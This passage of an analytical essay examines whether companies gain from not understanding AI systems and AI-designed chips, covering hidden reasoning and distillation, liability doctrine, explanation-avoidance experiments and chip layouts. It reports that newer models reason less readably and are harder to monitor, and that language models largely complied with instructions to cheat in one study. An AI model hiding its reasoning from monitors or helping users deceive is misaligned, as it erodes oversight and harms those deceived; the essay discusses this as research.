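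The reasons the companies give have shifted. OpenAI named competitive advantage in 2024, but its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, presents copying as a danger to safety and national security. Anthropic likewise warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the originals. That may well be true, but Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that both companies want the government to act against foreign rivals, which gives them an obvious reason to stress security over revenue. Either motive would lead them to hide the reasoning, so we can't tell from that how much each one counts.

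Hiding a model's reasoning may not protect it well against copying. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a copier can keep training its student model by trial and error after distillation. When they allowed for this, data easily available from existing services improved the student's reasoning as much as the full hidden text would have. OpenAI's comparison favoured exact reasoning, possibly because it included only light training of this kind.

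### From hiding reasoning to building models without it

OpenAI can read the reasoning it hides, so in the terms used here it has a secret explanation. The same fear of copying might lead a company to build models that never write their reasoning down. Hidden reasoning is valuable to rivals, and the 54% success rate against GPT-6 Astra shows that it can leak. If a model reasons internally, as numbers, there is no written reasoning for rivals to steal.

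Such a company would lose a lot, though. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to monitor chains of thought an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy, because it lets the company catch misbehaviour that the model's actions alone might not reveal. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose signatories include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, asks developers to consider how their design decisions affect monitorability. And if Javaheri and colleagues are right that rivals could still learn a great deal from the answers, the company would have given up its own view of the reasoning for little protection.

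Models are becoming harder to read. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on GPT-6 Astra's release, reports that the model is much better than its predecessor at working without a written chain of thought and at controlling what it writes. Astra also uses recurrent depth, running the same layers repeatedly to do more computation before each word. Although a suspicious reader might see this as a step towards reasoning that nobody can copy, OpenAI attributes the change to the model's greater capability and says that neither the architecture nor any direct training pressure on the reasoning caused it.

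Research from OpenAI supports the innocent explanation. Wang and colleagues found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, November 2026). A company trying to build a better model would therefore end up with a less readable one, whether or not it worried about rivals. Lindsey's report about Claude Mythos 5.2's unwritten reasoning fits this pattern.

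Secrecy may still play a part. OpenAI was studying its own models, and a company that fears copying may put less effort into keeping reasoning readable as its models improve. Stronger evidence would be a developer that could have kept the reasoning readable without losing performance and chose not to. OpenAI and Anthropic talk publicly about guarding their models' reasoning, but they have said nothing to suggest that they would prefer models without readable reasoning.

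### How much developers disclose

AI companies can keep many things private besides reasoning. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, how the models work and how people use them. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies. Seven submitted their own reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, which included Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

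Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that AI companies' average transparency score fell significantly from the year before, to 40. The best of the ten companies in the index's first edition, in 2023, scored between 47 and 54, and the average rose by 21 points in 2024. Part of the later fall may come from changes in which companies the index covers.

Fear of copying could explain some of this, but the scores vary too much for it to explain everything. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed far more than the rest and earned around five times as many points for disclosure about the data and other resources behind their models, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Business customers may insist on knowing more. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes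 that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. Like the survey on trade secrets, the index doesn't show whether a company is hiding an explanation or doesn't have one.

### Who receives the explanation

How much an explanation helps competitors depends on who gets it. Copying any but the simplest models takes many answers or explanations. A borrower who receives one counterfactual learns about one decision. A competitor would have to collect hundreds or thousands, perhaps under false names, as Anthropic accused other laboratories of doing. A lender can make this harder by checking customers' identities and limiting how many questions they ask, but it has no such control over explanations it publishes for everyone.

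Regulators and outside evaluators pose less risk because they have no competing product to sell. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute of how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning. Developers can also publish measurements without publishing the reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. A rival would learn little from these indicators about how to build a better model.

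Limiting the number of questions customers can ask would not help a company that sells an AI-designed chip, because the reason the chip's filter works might fit in one sentence, which a single customer could pass on. A confidentiality agreement would let the company sue that customer, but once the company publishes the explanation, every competitor may use it.

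## Whether not knowing lowers a firm's liability

The person most likely to force a company to produce an explanation is someone its product has injured. If an engineer's notes show that the company knew why its chip overheats, the injured person's lawyer will present them to a jury. Whether the company would be better off not knowing the cause depends on what the injured person has to prove.

### What the injured person has to prove

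Ignorance protects a firm most under rules that depend on what the defendant knew or intended. Fraud generally requires that a seller knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A company that sincerely believes its chip is safe hasn't lied by saying so, even if the chip later catches fire. Market manipulation generally requires an intention to affect prices. American courts usually reserve punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, for malice or conscious disregard of a danger.

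Not knowing about a flaw protects a company less where recklessness is enough to make it liable. A company is reckless if it knows about a substantial and unjustified risk and takes it anyway. Suppose a company sells an unexplained chip for use in pacemakers after very little testing. It may not know of any flaw, but it knows that it doesn't understand the chip, and a jury might call the sale reckless for that reason.

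Negligence depends more on what the company should have found out than on what it knew, so ignorance is a defence only if it was reasonable. If a cheap tool could have explained the design and competitors routinely use it, failing to use it may itself be negligent. If no such tool exists, the court will probably ask whether the company tested the product properly.

The customer may also be the careless party. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, points out that most AI tools help people make decisions, in fields such as medicine and financial advice where negligence rules already apply. An explanation gives a doctor a chance to catch the tool's mistake, but also makes the doctor easier to blame for missing it.

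Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes however careful the maker was, so in principle not knowing how a design works doesn't reduce its liability. But the injured person still has to prove the defect, and in many American states somebody who blames a product's design must show that a safer alternative was feasible. An expert who can't tell why a layout works will struggle to say which other layout would have worked as well. Claims that the maker should have warned its customers usually depend on what it knew or should have known.

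A company has less protection if it keeps an explanation secret than if it has no explanation at all. An American court can order a defendant to hand over relevant documents before trial, including trade secrets, and lawyers can question the defendant's engineers under oath. The law also usually treats what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company, so an explanation can count as the company's knowledge even if no executive has read it.

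### When courts treat ignorance as knowledge

Under the long-standing doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat a defendant who deliberately avoided confirming a probable wrong as having known about it. The leading American case is Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent dispute over a deep fryer.

The French company SEB had patented a fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him that the product was a copy. He didn't find SEB's patent. When SEB sued Pentalpha for encouraging retailers to infringe it, Pentalpha replied that it hadn't known the patent existed.

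The Supreme Court ruled for SEB in 2011. Its opinion in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, which FindLaw reproduces, sets out two requirements for wilful blindness:

1. The defendant must actually believe there is a high probability that a fact is true.
2. The defendant must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

The lower court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that test because a known risk may fall short of a high probability, and because a person can be indifferent without actively trying to stay ignorant.

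Using a model that nobody can explain would rarely meet these requirements by itself. The company must suspect a specific problem, such as that its chip overheats or that its lending model penalises women, and not just know that opaque models sometimes go wrong. A company that puts the chance of a particular defect at one in ten also falls short, because it doesn't think the defect highly probable. And if no available method could have explained the model, the company didn't avoid an explanation by using it.

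A company faces a greater risk of liability if it turns down an explanation it could have had. If tests suggest that a chip overheats and a manager tells the engineers not to investigate, a jury could find that the company suspected a problem and deliberately avoided confirming it. Ordering a safety review but keeping the worrying tests from the reviewer would be much like what Pentalpha did to its lawyer. If the company had no warning signs, though, even refusing a free explanation would probably not be enough for such a finding.

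The doctrine therefore catches companies that stop looking once they suspect a problem more reliably than companies that arrange from the start never to look. A company that wanted to stay ignorant would do best to adopt an opaque model before anyone had grounds for suspicion, and to cite the model's better performance as the reason. If the performance really was better, a court could not easily tell this company from an innocent one.

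### Whether opaque AI defeats tests of intent and causation

In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), the lawyer Yavar Bathaee argues that opaque AI could put its users beyond the reach of many laws. Courts usually infer intent from people's emails, testimony and behaviour. They can also infer it from ordinary software, because somebody wrote its instructions. In the first American case to end in a criminal conviction for using a fast trading program to place deceptive orders, the programmer testified that the trader had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy".

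A trained neural network contains no such instruction. Bathaee imagines a trader who gives a network a stream of market data, a Twitter account and the goal of making a profit. The network begins to retweet news around the time of its trades and to place orders that it then cancels. One of its stocks crashes, and the network makes money. Investors sue, but the trader can truthfully say that he never asked for any of this and doesn't know what the retweets were for. If the law requires proof that he intended to distort the price, Bathaee thinks he will almost never be liable.

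A similar problem arises under laws that depend on a person's reasons. In another of Bathaee's examples, a bank uses AI to value the homes behind the mortgage securities it sells. American securities law treats a valuation as an opinion, so an investor who thinks it was wrong must also show that the bank didn't believe it, or that the bank misled investors about its basis. The bank does believe its model, and nobody can prove that the model gave too little weight to the size of the houses, even if it did.

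The last step in Bathaee's argument is causation. Defendants generally pay only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. He reasons that if even the creator of an AI system can't foresee what it will do, a reasonable person can't either.

Several legal scholars think courts can establish intent without examining an AI's internal workings. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that courts routinely infer intent, attribute it to people and even resort to fictions about it, so legal intent has never been a simple report of somebody's mental state. A jury could infer the trader's intent from the fact that he watched the network cancel thousands of orders and left it running. Bathaee similarly concedes in a footnote that a trader may be wilfully blind if he suspects his AI of placing deceptive orders and neither monitors nor limits it.

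Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, accept that today's AI programs don't have intentions as people do, and share the worry that rules based on intent might shield their use from liability. One alternative is to judge people by the risk of the system they deployed. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) proposes asking whether each person or company acted responsibly, given what they knew of the system's tendencies. This standard doesn't require an explanation, because a trader can learn from testing that a program tends to cancel orders without learning why. But it would favour a company that had tested less and so knew less, unless courts also asked what the company ought to have known.

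The argument about causation is weakest for physical products. The systems Bathaee discusses make new decisions every day, whereas a chip or a pill stays as it was when the company made it. If an AI-designed battery controller catches fire, investigators can examine the burnt part and test others from the same batch. They may need to know why the circuit failed, but they don't need to know why the AI chose it. Courts also don't generally require a defendant to have foreseen exactly how an accident would happen, as long as that kind of harm was foreseeable. Fire is a foreseeable result of selling a faulty battery controller.

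Bathaee proposes a sliding scale on which liability broadens as an AI system becomes less transparent and less supervised. If the law requires reasons, the user of an autonomous black box would have to show that its decisions were justified. If nobody supervised the system, a court would ask whether it was reasonable to deploy it at all, and the user might be liable for effects that nobody foresaw.

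He opposes strict liability as a general rule, although he would accept something equivalent in the most dangerous settings. He argues that developers can't take precautions or buy suitable insurance against harm they can't predict, and that the risk would deter small firms. His insurance point seems too strong. An insurer can set a premium from how often a product fails, just as car insurers set premiums without knowing why any particular driver will crash. A completely new kind of product has no such record, so his objection may hold for the first few years.

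### What ignorance is worth in money

An example with invented numbers shows how these rules could affect a company's decision. A company is about to sell an AI-designed part that has a 0.1 probability of a hidden defect. If the part is defective it will injure somebody, who will have a 0.2 probability of winning $20 million in court. An explanation would cost $0.3 million and would reveal any defect, which the company could then repair for $5 million. The expected costs are:

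- Without an explanation: 0.1 × 0.2 × $20 million = $0.4 million
- With an explanation: $0.3 million + 0.1 × $5 million = $0.8 million

The company saves $0.4 million by staying ignorant. If the injured person's chance of winning rises to 0.6, ignorance costs $1.2 million and the explanation is cheaper. The two cost the same when the chance is 0.4.

Most of the saving in the first case is the price of the explanation. If the explanation were free, having it would cost the company an average of $0.5 million in repairs, which is still $0.1 million more than not having it. But this assumes that the company has to repair any defect it finds. If the injured person's chance of winning stayed at 0.2 whatever the company knew, the company could leave the defect alone and expect to pay $4 million, which is less than the repair would cost. A free explanation would therefore leave the company worse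 off only if knowing about the defect made the lawsuit easier to win or added punitive damages, or if its managers were unwilling to sell a part they knew was dangerous.

Society would benefit if the company bought the explanation, because selling the part unexamined causes $2 million of harm on average, while finding and repairing defects costs $0.8 million. The company ignores this benefit because injured people who lose in court bear most of the harm.

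### Rules that make opacity costly

New European rules should raise an injured person's chances of winning when a product is hard to understand. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that companies first market or put into service from 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability, so the injured person doesn't have to show that the maker knew of a defect or was careless. It counts software as a product, and the maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product.

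Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. Judges must weigh the defendant's interest in its trade secrets and can take steps to keep them confidential, but trade secrets aren't automatically exempt from disclosure. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

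At this stage a company still gains from having no explanation, because it can't disclose what it doesn't have. But it would have to disclose its test results and perhaps the model itself, which the claimant's experts could then study. A court can also require a party to present its evidence in an easily understood form, if the cost and effort would be proportionate.

The bigger change concerns proof. Even after disclosure, technical or scientific complexity can make it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the injury. Such complexity used to defeat claims, but the court must now presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. To rebut the presumption, the company must persuade the court that the product was sound or that something else caused the injury. That is harder for a company that doesn't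 know how its own product works, although good test data might be enough.

Ignorance could still matter under one of the directive's exemptions. A company escapes liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" didn't allow anyone to discover the defect when it marketed the product or while it still controlled it. The word "objective" means a company can't rely on its own failure to look. Showing that nobody could explain the design isn't enough either, because ordinary testing can reveal a defect that nobody can explain. The exemption should become harder to use as methods of interpreting AI improve.

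Only individuals, or people acting for them, can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, lost data or damage to property not used exclusively for work. So a carmaker can't use it to recover its losses on a batch of faulty chips, and an investor can't use it to recover money lost to a bad trading model. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) is a discussion of the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament who wants new rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

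A company whose insurer pays for any harm has less reason to look for defects, but that protection may be shrinking. According to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a 2026 opinion piece in American Banker, standard clauses that took effect on 1 January allow American insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and AI vendors' contracts cap the vendors' liability at twelve months of fees. A bank that uses a vendor's model may therefore have to pay for most of the harm itself. According to the same piece, American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025.

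In the invented example, a fully insured company would bear little of the $20 million award, while an uninsured one would bear all of it. But these clauses exclude generative AI as a category, whether or not anyone can explain it, so a company that came to understand its model would regain cover only if the insurer chose to offer better terms in return. It is also unclear whether the clauses would apply to a fire caused by an ordinary-looking chip that an AI system had designed.

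### Whether people avoid explanations to avoid blame

The rules above give companies reasons to stay ignorant, but companies may not act on them. The most direct evidence about behaviour is Alex Chan's loan experiment, described earlier, and its design helps show why people turned down free explanations.

Rand (2026) reports in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* that Chan recruited 2,512 people online to play the loan officers. The AI gave one borrower in each pair less than a 10% chance of default and the other more than 90%. An officer could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund both. Some officers received a fixed $0.50 bonus, while others could earn a $1.00 bonus that depended on repayment.

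*Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), the experiment's registered plan, describes three versions of the explanation. The first was a vague account of how a neural network predicts risk. The second added the financial facts that had counted against the high-risk borrower, and the third also added race and gender. Before choosing whether to look at the explanation, some officers received a hint about which kind of factor the AI might have used.

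Chan found that officers paid for repayment were 8.8 percentage points more likely than the others to avoid the explanation. This gap almost vanished in the version without demographics, in which officers were to learn whether each borrower's phone number was odd or even instead of the borrower's race and gender. When explanations showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, officers were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Officers who avoided the explanation were avoiding information that might well have changed their decisions.

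Guilt doesn't account for all of the low demand for explanations. Participants in Chan's second experiment also undervalued them, even though the experiment didn't involve race or gender.

Chan also tested how outsiders judge people who choose not to know. Participants could pay a small amount to reduce the earnings of officers who had followed a biased recommendation. They took away 13.3% of the earnings of officers paid for repayment, and the penalties were 51% higher for officers who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had influenced the AI. If jurors feel the same way and learn that a company deliberately avoided an explanation, the company may do worse in court than the legal tests suggest.

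People can also avoid blame by leaving the details to a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked participants to report ten private die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported. The less precisely participants had to say what they wanted, the more they cheated. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote explicit rules for a machine and about 50% of those who chose the data to train it on. Of those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% asked for full accuracy.

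A company that tells a model to maximise profit is in a similar position, and if the model is unexplainable, nobody can trace how that goal led to a harmful result. But the same study has evidence that people don't seek out deniability, even though they take advantage of it when they have it. In a second version, participants could choose between using the machine and reporting the rolls themselves. Köbis and colleagues expected more people to choose the machine when its instructions were vague, but about half chose it whichever kind of instructions they could give.

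Part of the danger is that machines are more likely than employees to follow instructions to cheat. When Köbis and colleagues let people write instructions in ordinary language, about half of the human assistants refused to cheat fully, although they would have earned more by complying. GPT-4 and three other language models overwhelmingly complied. Newer models may refuse more often.

Some companies might escape blame more easily by offering explanations. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that a system that gives reasons for its decisions can seem to deserve the blame for them, which draws attention away from its developers. A post-hoc explanation can also shift blame to the person the decision was about. If a lender tells a rejected applicant that a higher income would have changed the result,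 the applicant may seem to be at fault, even with no realistic way to earn more. Lima and colleagues warn that developers could exploit both effects.

This argument is conceptual. Lima and colleagues didn't run an experiment to test it, but they cite studies in which people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. If the argument is right, a company worried mainly about its reputation would want an explanation that sounds convincing, whether or not it is accurate. An opaque model with a post-hoc explanation would serve that purpose well.

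These experiments are better evidence about employees than about companies, because none of the participants risked a lawsuit and most were playing for a dollar or less. A company also makes thousands of similar decisions, so outsiders can find a pattern of bias in its results without any explanation. The company may also have a legal duty to give reasons, as American lenders do when they reject an applicant.

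But companies act through their employees. If a lender pays its loan officers according to repayment, they may never open the explanations, even though nobody in charge decided that they shouldn't. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result from a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers described an AI system as an employee, managers caught 18% fewer errors. They also assigned 9 percentage points less responsibility to individuals and 8 points more to the AI. The managers weren't choosing whether to see an explanation, but the result suggests that people inside companies also shift some of the blame to a machine.

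The Product Liability Directive will soon let researchers study companies themselves. It makes unexplained defects more expensive for firms whose products can injure people or damage their homes, but does little for customers whose only losses are commercial. If fear of liability has been discouraging companies from understanding their designs, those firms should start spending more on explanations than firms whose products can cause only commercial losses.

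## Chip design and layouts engineers cannot explain

The best-known unexplainable designs are parts of radio chips, which send and receive signals in phones, car radars and satellites. Besides transistors, these chips contain passive structures, pieces of metal that filter, split or combine signals without their own power supply. Engineers usually design these structures from familiar shapes such as spirals and straight lines, then adjust the dimensions until a simulation gives the right result.

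### How AI designs a circuit backwards

In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design...*, Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024) started from the behaviour they wanted and had a computer look for a shape that produced it. The team, from Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, treated a patch of chip as a grid of tiles, each either metal or empty. According to *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, a summary of the work, the largest patches were half a millimetre wide and had 25 × 25 tiles. Such a grid allows 2⁶²⁵, or about 10¹⁸⁸, layouts, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

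Simulating a layout in full is slow, so the researchers trained neural networks to look at a picture of one and predict how it would reflect, transmit or radiate a signal. The search then went as follows:

1. Generate 4,000 random layouts and predict how each would behave.
2. Select those that come closest to the target.
3. Alter the selected layouts at random to make 4,000 new ones, and repeat.

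This took about six minutes for a patch 0.3 millimetres wide, compared with 21 days by traditional methods. The team had some of the designs manufactured, and these performed much as the networks had predicted.

*Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* (Sullivan, 2025) quotes Kaushik Sengupta, who led the research, as saying of the AI-produced layouts, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." The physics is well understood, and an engineer can simulate the currents in a layout and predict what it will do. But engineers can't derive a design rule from the pattern. The designer of a conventional filter knows that lengthening a certain line will lower the frequency, while nobody can say which tiles in one of these grids determine how it performs or which ones to change.

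Engineers can much more easily explain why the computer chose the layout, which came closest to the target among those the search tried. This is especially clear in a University of Southern California project because it uses no neural network. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes how Vinay Chenna's algorithm starts with a simple shape, such as a spiral, and adds or removes metal at random on up to seven layers. It runs a full simulation after each change and keeps the change only if performance improves. Anyone can follow every step, yet Chenna says he can't explain why the resulting shapes work. His supervisor, Hossein Hashemi, has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years and can't say why the computer's designs are better than his own.

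The difficulty therefore comes from searching an enormous space of shapes, and better tools for looking inside neural networks would not remove it. Nor does it come from secrecy, since both groups published their work. Tower Semiconductor, a commercial chipmaker, has manufactured Chenna's chips by its standard process, which shows that unexplained designs are already good enough for a factory, but not that anyone would turn down an explanation.

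### Reading the layouts afterwards

Researchers have begun to explain some of these layouts. For *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design...*, Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026) at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden mapped the electric field across an AI-designed filter. The filter let through signals up to 7 gigahertz and cut those above 9.5 gigahertz to less than a hundredth of their power. The field formed patterns like those of coupled lines or stubs (short dead-end branches), which are standard textbook parts.

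A more ambitious attempt comes from Sengupta's own laboratory. In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 layouts as plain text, with no calculator or simulator, and asked it to describe each one as an equivalent circuit, a diagram of ordinary components that would behave the same way. The model correctly worked out how the metal was connected in all 22 layouts, but its numerical estimates were rougher. Its error on the eight layouts from an evolutionary search was 0.30, on a scale where always guessing a standard value gives an average error of 0.76. It also misjudged the intended frequency of all five layouts designed for 40 gigahertz, placing them between 55 and 90 gigahertz.

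The researchers then asked the model to repair seven designs that had missed their specifications. It could change at most twelve tiles and see the results of five simulations. All seven improved, and five met their specifications. In one design, the model identified a block of metal as a capacitor plate connected only to ground, and changed two tiles to connect it to the signal path. It predicted that the loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels, and the simulated loss was 0.46 decibels.

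A correct prediction about a change is good evidence that the model had captured how that part of the layout works. But Zhou and Sengupta ran each repair only once and did not check whether random edits, with the same number of simulations, would have worked as well. Also, an equivalent circuit may show how a layout works without showing why the search beats experienced designers.

Each reading cost about $2.20 and each repair about $3.60. At those prices, a company with a layout of this kind can hardly claim that looking for an explanation was too expensive. Some of these designs may be difficult to explain rather than unexplainable. Chenna's multilayer chips could be much harder to read, and nobody has reported a similar test on them.

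### Industrial use

Chip companies are interested in the method. In 2025 Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* announced a grant of nearly $10 million for Sengupta's project from a public-private semiconductor consortium. The defence contractor RTX and the design-software companies Keysight and Cadence were partners, and senior staff from Qualcomm, Nokia Bell Labs and others were to advise. Researchers on a parallel project at UT Austin are developing a startup, CircuitGenie, to sell that project's results.

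Keysight's *Custom End-to-End AI System Multiplies Productivity and Boosts RFIC Performance* describes commercial results from Sphere Semi, a Californian startup whose AI generates and tests hundreds of layouts for radio switches and filters. The filters take up over 30% less area, and the switches let through about a quarter as much unwanted signal. The article is partly an advertisement, since Keysight sells the software that Sphere Semi used. It does not establish whether Sphere Semi's engineers understand the layouts.

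Smaller filters are reason enough to buy such a tool. Chenna says chip area costs between $5,000 and $200,000 per square millimetre, and Hashemi expects design cycles that now take six months to a year to take two weeks or less. With savings that large, companies would adopt these designs even if they found the lack of an explanation a nuisance.

### What a rival can do with a photograph

A rival that buys a chip can copy its layout without understanding it. Layouts of this kind should be easy to photograph, because the tiles in the Princeton designs were about 20 micrometres across, which is very large for a modern chip. The rival could also simulate the photographed pattern to learn how it behaves at every frequency. To copy the chip, it would need a similar manufacturing process, because the behaviour also depends on the thickness of the metal and the insulation around it.

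Adapting the layout is harder. *K-TRAIL* (Saha, Newell and colleagues, 2026) shows a layout in which adding a single tile of metal substantially changes how much signal gets through. A rival that wanted the same filter at a higher frequency could not just shrink the pattern, because the foundry fixes the thickness of the layers. Without an explanation, the rival would have to guess which tiles to change.

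The owner has the same problem if none of its staff know why the filter works. Its engineers can rerun the search with a new target, but so can a rival with the tools, and researchers have published the methods. Saha and colleagues also point out that many different layouts can behave almost identically. A rival's search could therefore find an equally good filter that looks nothing like the original, without any copying.

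An unexplained layout gives its owner little advantage over a competent competitor. The owner's advantage comes mostly from its search software, simulations and computing power, all of which it can keep in-house. An explanation of the layout would add to that advantage while it stayed secret, because only the owner would know how to adapt the chip.

### Copying a layout that nobody can analyse

Trade secret law generally permits reverse engineering, but the United States also protects chip layouts under a separate statute, the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984. The Act protects the pattern of a chip's layers for ten years if the owner registers it within two years of first selling the chip. It does not cover the ideas behind the pattern.

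Section 906 of title 17 of the U.S. Code makes an exception for reverse engineering. A competitor may reproduce a chip's layout solely to teach, analyse or evaluate the concepts or techniques in it. The competitor may then use the results to design and sell its own chip, as long as the new layout is original.

Both steps seem to assume that a layout contains ideas that a skilled engineer can extract. No court appears to have decided how the exception applies when nobody can extract them, so any answer is speculative. A tile-for-tile copy would presumably infringe, since it isn't original. The case is harder if a rival photographs the layout, uses it as the starting point for a search algorithm and sells the altered result. The rival could argue that simulating the layout counts as evaluating it. The owner could reply that the rival learned no concept or technique and only disguised a copy.

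Unexplainability might help the owner here. Competitors who rely on the exception usually point to records of their own analysis and design work, and even those may not be enough. In Brooktree v. AMD, the best-known case under the Act, AMD produced extensive such records, but the jury still found that it had copied the layout of a memory cell, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 1992. A rival that can't explain what it learned from a layout would probably have a weaker defence than AMD did.

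This is a weak reason for a company to remain ignorant, though. The exception depends on what the rival understood and did, so the owner would lose nothing by understanding the layout itself. Tools like the one Zhou and Sengupta tested could also give a rival an equivalent circuit for a few dollars, which the rival could present as the result of its own analysis. The owner's claim to the rights may also be uncertain, because the Act gives them first to the person who created the layout, or to that person's employer, and it is also untested whether an engineer who sets a target and starts a search has created the result.

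### Paying to be unreadable

Some chipmakers deliberately make their circuits hard to read. In camouflaging, they build logic gates that look the same under a microscope but perform different operations, for example by adding electrical contacts that don't connect to anything. A rival with a perfect photograph of the circuit can't tell what it computes. In logic locking, they add gates that make the chip produce wrong outputs until someone loads a secret key. This also protects against a dishonest factory, which has the full layout but not the key.

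*Security Analysis of Integrated Circuit Camouflaging* (2013), by Rajendran and colleagues, describes a camouflaged gate that could be any of three types. The gate took up four times the area, used 5.5 times the power and had 1.6 times the delay of an ordinary gate of the simplest type. Because of this overhead, a designer would camouflage only some of a chip's gates. The protection is also incomplete. In 2015, Subramanyan, Ray and Malik showed that an attacker with the locked design and one working chip could recover the key for most of the circuits they tried. Their attack rules out keys that would produce different outputs from the working chip's, and it chooses inputs that eliminate many keys at once.

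Companies that accept such costs clearly want outsiders not to understand their chips. But their own designers still understand the chips, so the companies accept these costs to protect an explanation they already have, which suggests that they value it.

An AI-designed radio layout is hard to read and may even perform better, but it protects against copying less well than camouflage does. Camouflage stops a rival from finding out what a circuit does, and so from copying it. With a pattern of tiles, anyone with a simulator can find out how the circuit behaves, and only the reason for that behaviour stays hidden.

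### The dispute over AlphaChip

The most public argument about AI and chip design concerns AlphaChip, Google's system for arranging the large blocks of a chip, such as its memories. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Google researchers reported that it could place these blocks in under six hours and do better than human designers. AlphaChip learns by trial and error, placing one block at a time and receiving a score based on the estimated wire length, how tightly the parts are packed and how congested the wires are.

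Google published the method but withheld much of what outsiders needed to check it. The fullest critique is Igor Markov's *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). He writes that Google released its code seven months after the paper, with important parts missing, and never released the designs of the Google chips it had tested the system on. Google's paper also didn't mention that the system used starting positions from commercial software, which improved key measures by 7 to 10% in later tests.

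Researchers at the University of California San Diego reconstructed the missing parts and tested the system on public chip designs. It did worse than both a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s. A second group inside Google, with access to the company's own chip designs, had also found that simulated annealing did better. A researcher whom Google dismissed in 2022 alleged fraud in a lawsuit. *Nature* put a warning on the paper in 2023 while it investigated, then removed the warning a year later and published an addendum by the authors.

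Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software and so had a commercial interest in the question. AlphaChip's creators replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024). They pointed out that Markov had co-authored the second Google group's paper without saying so in his review. They also argued that the San Diego team had not run the method as published, because it skipped the practice on earlier chips that AlphaChip is supposed to learn from, used far less computing power, stopped training too early and chose outdated test chips. They added that Google had used AlphaChip in several of its own products.

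Markov had already answered some of this. Google had said in its instructions that the practice stage wasn't needed to reproduce the results, and when the San Diego team trained for longer, some measures improved while others got worse. The San Diego results are strong evidence about the code Google released, but weaker evidence about the version Google uses internally, which outsiders can't test without the company's data.

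Neither side says that AlphaChip's layouts are unexplainable. The critics can explain why they think some of them are poor. AlphaChip places blocks only at points on a coarse grid, which pushes them apart and lengthens the wires between them. On one public test chip, the wiring came to 44.1 units, compared with 27.5 for an older program without that restriction. The dispute is about data and methods that Google has but won't share. Google may have an ordinary competitive reason for not releasing its own chip designs, but its refusal isn't evidence of whether it would prefer not to understand them.

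### What chip engineers want from their tools

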